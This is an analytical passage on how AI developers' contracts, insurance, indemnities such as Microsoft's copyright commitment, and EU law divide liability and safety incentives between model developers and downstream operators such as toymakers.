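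The threat is also weaker for downloaded weights, because the operator keeps a working copy. The developer can withhold only later versions and technical support, so V is the value of those alone. V might be substantial for a fast-changing coding tool, but a maker of talking toy bears may never need another version if the current one works well enough. The developer can still sue for breach of the licence, but it would have to prove the breach and then collect from an operator with few assets.

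### When insurance helps

Insurance can supply the money an operator lacks, but a judgment-proof operator has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the party would never have borne. The proportion is far higher for rare disasters. If both companies are careful, a fair premium for cover of 20,000 is 10 per period, while an uninsured operator with assets of 100 expects to lose only 0.05. The developer or the law would therefore have to require operators to buy cover.

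The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the insured party's care. Shavell considers a person with assets of $100,000 who can reduce the probability of a harm larger than his assets by 0.001. Without insurance, the reduction is worth $100 to him. With cover of $500,000 and an insurer that can observe his care, it is worth $500, because his premium falls by that much. Similarly, if the insurer can observe safeguards, an operator with full cover for the rare disaster would pay a premium of 10 with them and 30 without them, so it would be willing to spend 12 on them.

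That calculation assumes the developer is careful. But if the operator's insurer pays for everything, the developer has nothing at stake and drops its own safeguards. For the size of their losses and premiums to motivate both companies, the operator would need cover of at least 12,000 and the developer would have to bear another 12,000. The total of at least 24,000 is more than the whole loss. This is the same sharing problem as before, except that the developer now shares the loss with the insurer instead of the operator.

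The insurer can solve this problem by making safeguards a condition of cover instead of rewarding them with a lower premium. Suppose the operator needs cover of 8,000 to hold a licence, and the insurer provides it only after checking the operator's filters. The operator then has to maintain the filters to stay in business, and the developer bears the other 12,000, which is just enough to keep the developer careful. This works only if the insurer keeps checking after it sells the policy.

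Shavell shows that a party with compulsory full cover takes no care if the insurer can't see its safeguards. Partial cover also weakens the incentive, because the premium uses up assets that the party would otherwise have had at stake. The loss of incentive is small for an operator whose own assets gave it an incentive of only 0.1, and the victims at least receive their money. The loss is much larger for an operator that could have paid 60 after an ordinary harm and would therefore have been careful.

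Shavell expects insurers to be good at checking safety devices, which they can inspect cheaply, and bad at checking conduct, such as how well a power company trains its staff. Likewise, an insurer can check an AI product's filters more easily than its human review. The developer of a hosted model sees some of the traffic, so it may be a better inspector than the insurer. If so, the insurer could rely on the developer's audits.

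The alternative is to license only operators with a minimum level of assets. Shavell finds that this can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care, because it doesn't weaken the incentives of those who qualify. But a minimum also excludes some parties whose activities are worth more than the harm they cause, so the best requirement is lower than the harm. A developer could reasonably ask a toymaker to show assets of 60 for ordinary harms, but it would have to ask for 12,000 for the rare disaster, which would exclude nearly every operator.

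Even where insurance for victims' losses makes sense, the contract should forbid the operator from insuring against fines for failed audits. Shavell notes that parties can't buy liability insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. If a policy covered the operator's fine of 50, the operator would no longer bear the only penalty in the example that it can afford.

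## What current AI contracts and laws require of operators

A large bank can negotiate its own contract with a developer, but a small toymaker normally accepts standard terms by clicking a button or starting to use the model. Under those terms, the operator bears most of the loss if a user is injured. The developer promises to help the operator mainly with claims that the model or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property.

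### Four sets of terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require Anthropic to defend a paying customer against intellectual-property claims and pay any judgment. The customer must do the same for Anthropic if a claim relates to what the customer or its users typed in, or to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy. Neither company has to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the other's breach of the contract or the law.

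OpenAI's May 2025 agreement puts more liability on the operator, who must cover any third-party claim related to its application, even if it has broken no rule. If a child's parents sued OpenAI over something a toy had said, a toymaker on these terms would have to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to January 1, 2026, so this clause may have changed.

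Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's general customer agreement, last updated in June (AWS, 2026), requires customers to cover any third-party claim concerning their own or their users' use of the services.

Operators can also use models whose weights anyone can download. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* links to the licences of several Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released under the Apache License 2.0. This general software licence from 2004 supplies the model as is, disclaims nearly all liability and contains no safety duties. An operator that downloads such a model has no contractual claim on Alibaba if the model hurts somebody, and Alibaba has no promise from the operator either.

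| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | June 17, 2025 | May 2025 (since replaced) | June 1, 2026 | January 2004 |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Claims the operator covers | Those over inputs or misuse | Those over its application, content or misuse | Any over its or its users' use | None |
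| Cap on other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Supplier owes almost nothing |
| Safeguards | Decide where outputs need human review | Don't bypass safety measures | Configure the services properly | None |
| Checks on the operator | Must answer reasonable requests for information | OpenAI may use content to prevent abuse | AWS scans traffic and may ask for information | None |
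| What the operator must report | A compromised account | Unauthorised access | No general duty, but it must suspend users it knows are breaking the rules | Nothing |
| Grounds for suspension | Reasonable belief in a violation | A violation, a legal requirement or a security emergency | A material breach, or a risk to security or of liability | None for unsafe use |

Anthropic's page shows no date, and the one in the table comes from ConductAtlas.

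### What these terms do to each company's stake

In the running example, terms like OpenAI's put the operator's share of the loss close to 1. If the operator can pay 100, only the operator maintains safeguards, and the total is 42.

Capping the developer's liability at a year's fees doesn't necessarily rule out a better contract. A single operator would have to pay the developer $60 million a year to put $60 million at stake. But if one set of the developer's safeguards protects a hundred operators, it needs only $600,000 at stake with each, and plenty of companies might spend that much a year on a model. The bigger obstacle is that the developer rarely owes anything for the cap to limit. Anthropic and AWS supply their services "as is", and OpenAI promises only that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A dangerous reply doesn't in itself breach any of these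 terms. Even if the operator could prove a breach, all three companies exclude indirect losses, and the developer would probably argue that compensation paid to a child's family was an indirect loss.

A contract between two companies can't stop a victim from suing the developer. Suppose courts always held the developer liable for whatever the operator could not pay. The operator's assets would then determine its share of the loss. If the loss were 100, an operator with assets of 15 would neglect its safeguards, but the developer would have 85 at stake, enough to keep it careful. If the operator had 100, it would be careful and the developer would not. If it had 50, each company would have 50 at stake and neither would act. The same standard terms can therefore motivate the operator, the developer or neither, depending on the operator's assets.

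### Microsoft's copyright indemnity

The closest thing to the contracts that theory recommends is a promise called the Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against certain intellectual-property claims over AI output. Some covered products let the customer change the safety settings. One is Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. For these, Microsoft defends a claim only if the customer had every required safeguard in place in the product that generated the disputed output. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the requirements:

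- The product must include a standing instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright.
- The customer must test the product for copied material, deal with any significant continuing problem and keep a report of the results.
- A product that writes open-ended text must block text that a filter recognises as protected. It must also block jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions.
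- A product that writes code must also block jailbreaks, but it may label protected code instead of blocking it, if the customer then obeys the licence that the label cites.

Most of these rules date from December 2023. Customers can choose a filter that runs only after the output has appeared, but since May 2024 Microsoft has refused to cover text that such a filter flags. New rules for existing products take effect after six months, which gives a careful operator time to comply. None of the listed conditions applies to Copilots with fixed safety systems, which makes sense because their customers have no safety settings to manage.

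Under this commitment, a customer must demonstrate compliance when it asks Microsoft to defend a claim. Microsoft doesn't inspect anything in advance, so the companies pay for checking only when there is a claim, as Holmstrom recommended. The customer must hand over its test report, but Microsoft doesn't specify what would count as proof for the other requirements.

Use of the filters is probably the easiest to prove, because they run on Microsoft's own service, and its records may well show which settings the customer was using on a given day. The standing instruction is harder to prove, because the customer writes it and can change it at any time. The customer could prove it with a dated log of requests or, without one, the version history of its code. It would be wise to keep both for years, since copyright claims can arrive long after the output is generated.

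The testing requirement is the hardest to verify. A report can show that tests were run, but not that they were done well, and an arbitrator would have to decide what counts as "significant ongoing reproduction of third-party content". A customer that tests half-heartedly may also get a cleaner report than one that tests thoroughly, because thorough testing finds more copying, which the customer must then fix or risk losing its coverage.

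### Why the condition matters, and why full cover may be too much

Suppose the harm of 100 in the running example is a copyright judgment. The developer pays all of it if the operator can prove that its safeguards were in place, and otherwise the operator pays all of it. If the developer is careful, the operator can either spend 12 on safeguards or expect to lose 30, so it maintains them. The developer then faces the whole loss, so it maintains its own safeguards too. The total cost is 34, and nobody has to pay an outsider.

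That works because the operator can prove all of its effort. Suppose instead, as in the attestation example, that the operator puts 9 of its 12 into a filter and 3 into human review. Each reduces the probability of harm by 0.1, but the operator can prove only the filter.

| What the developer pays | What the operator does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss, unconditionally | Nothing | 42 |
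| The whole loss, if the filter was on | Runs the filter | 41 |
| 60 per cent of the loss if the filter was on, otherwise nothing | Runs the filter and reviews output | 34 |

Under full cover, an operator that has turned on the filter is safe from any claim, so it gains nothing from the review. If it still bears 40 per cent of the claim, the review costs it 3 and saves it 4. The developer then has 60 at stake, which is just enough to make its own safeguards worthwhile. Making cover conditional on the filter secures the effort that the operator can prove, and partial cover gives it a reason to make the effort that it can't. A developer that wants its customers to do more than meet the listed conditions should therefore consider covering somewhat less than the whole claim.

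Microsoft's indemnity gives Microsoft a financial stake in how the model behaves, and Microsoft's care matters because it runs the filters. But OpenAI trained the model, and the indemnity gives it no added reason to train carefully unless the contract between the two companies passes some of the cost back to OpenAI.

### Similar promises with looser conditions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated November 13, similarly withdraw cover for output if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. AWS's service terms of May 2026 also deny cover to a customer that fails to enable "available filters and other tools", and they require customers to keep records that show whether they qualify. Customers of both companies have to work out for themselves which features count, whereas a Microsoft customer or an arbitrator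 can check the customer's settings one by one against Microsoft's list.

AWS's promise covers the output of listed Amazon products, such as its Nova models, but not the output of other developers' models. It has no damages cap. Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock under terms with the same indemnities and cap as the terms on its website.

OpenAI's promise also lapses if somebody modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI didn't provide. Read literally, this excludes almost any talking toy, since the toymaker supplies the speaker and perhaps a filter of its own. Such an exclusion is useless as an incentive, because the operator loses its cover however careful it is, and OpenAI loses its stake in the result. Anthropic's version is better designed because it excludes a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, which leaves Anthropic with a stake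 in faults that come from the model itself.

All of these promises concern intellectual property. None of them would have covered an injury to a child who found the matches.

### Who watches the operator

Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the model. But Anthropic's terms give it no right to inspect a toymaker's premises or records, and they set no fine for a missing safeguard. The only audit clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets a customer request, once a year, an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's own security controls. That report may reassure a customer about its data, but it doesn't show how carefully OpenAI trained the model to refuse a child's questions.

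When an operator gets a model through a reseller, it is less obvious who monitors its use. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page in the documentation for AWS's European cloud, AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automatic classifier has flagged. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic and checks it automatically. Some customers can obtain exemptions. An earlier version of the page described the whole process as automated, with no human review.

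AWS doesn't share this retained traffic with the model's developer. Its May 2026 terms allow it to give a developer information about a customer's use of a model, but not the content, and the developer can't access a version that the customer has fine-tuned. The developer could improve the model but may never see how it failed on Bedrock. AWS also offers a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic itself processes the content, so an operator buying Anthropic's models through AWS can choose how much Anthropic sees.

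These arrangements change quickly. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that on September 2 AWS removed a passage requiring customers' explicit consent to transfer their content to Anthropic for abuse detection. The new wording refers to an opt-in described in the documentation.

If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account and asks for an explanation. It may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. This audit takes very little effort, and a failure to answer is easy to prove. But it is hard to tell from a reply whether an operator is careful, because a careless one can describe its safeguards just as fluently.

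### Acting on suspicion

Suspension is the strongest penalty in the standard terms because the developer needs little evidence to use it. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer or any of its users is violating the rules, and it owes nothing for the damage the suspension causes. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A developer can therefore act on neglect it has seen but could not prove.

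The developer's freedom to suspend access hurts careful operators, who can't recover their losses if the developer is wrong. An operator that expects suspension to be more or less random has little reason to spend money avoiding it. In its 2025 terms, OpenAI reduces the problem slightly by promising reasonable efforts to limit a suspension to what a security emergency requires and to restore access once the customer has fixed the cause.

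The penalty also depends on the developer finding out, and the standard terms do little to ensure that it does. The notice clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements concern compromised accounts and legal claims. An operator that wants Anthropic to defend a claim has to report it promptly, which gives the operator an incentive to report, but only for claims that Anthropic covers. If a toy bear frightens or injures a child and nobody sues, these clauses neither require the toymaker to tell the developer nor reward it for doing so, and the report might lead to a suspension.

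### Duties that nobody can check

Several clauses worded as safety requirements depend on judgments that neither the provider nor the customer could prove. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate. OpenAI's service terms require customers who use its agents to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". An older version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* calls for meaningful human oversight, strong technical limits and thorough testing.

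Such clauses let a developer suspend an operator that has plainly done nothing, and they help assign blame after a disaster. But they can't do much to raise effort from poor to good, because no arbitrator could tell at what point oversight became meaningful.

A developer could replace some of these words with numbers. It could, for example, require a toymaker to have a person read at least one in ten flagged conversations within a day and keep a signed log of each reading. The log would not show how attentively the person read. To avoid the backfiring effect, the number should apply to the toymaker's own work, not the safety of the finished bear.

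Compliance with OpenAI's 2025 ban on letting minors use its services without a parent's consent can be only partly verified. A toymaker can record that someone ticked a consent box, but neither it nor OpenAI can be sure that the person was a parent.

### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act gives operators duties that developers don't have to negotiate for. It distinguishes a deployer, which uses an AI system in its work, from a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name. An operator can be either. A bank that buys a loan-assessment tool is a deployer. A toymaker that sells a talking bear under its own brand is probably the provider of that system, even though another company trained the model.

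Deployers of systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people. They must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Providers have heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A talking toy bear may not count as high-risk, because that depends partly on whether its AI serves a safety function.

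A private contract could also require logs and incident reports, but the two companies could quietly agree to ignore it. They cannot release each other from a duty owed to a regulator, which can demand the records even if both would prefer to discard them. The regulator's fines go to the government, so they add to the companies' combined losses without giving either company a reason to hope the other fails. But a regulator can establish only that a bank assigned a trained employee to oversee its system, not that the employee checked the system's outputs before approving them.

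The revised Product Liability Directive does more to expose the developer to liability. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. An injured person can recover the full amount from either. If courts treat a hosted model as a component of a toy, which seems likely, an injured child's family could sue the developer directly, and the cap of 12 months' fees would not limit their claim. The two companies could still divide the damages between themselves afterwards under their contract.

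The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A toymaker has no right under the standard terms to see which tests a developer skipped before a launch, but an injured child's lawyers might obtain the test records. This gives both companies a reason to keep good records. However, the court can order disclosure only after somebody has been hurt, and it judges whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect rather than how hard each company tried. The directive also doesn't cover every harm, so a person whose loan a bank wrongly refused would need some other law.

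Neither law deals fully with operators that alter a model. Williams and colleagues consider whether regulators should place duties directly on these downstream developers. There are many of them and few make dangerous changes, so direct rules would burden a large number of harmless firms. Regulators could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do to its model. That is easier to enforce against a handful of large companies, but it can't restrain an operator that already has the weights.

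The EU has set one threshold that an outsider could check. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties for it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Invoices and usage records show how much computing power a company used, so this is far easier to prove than how careful the company was. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since the fine-tuning that got GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions must have used a tiny fraction of what the original training used.
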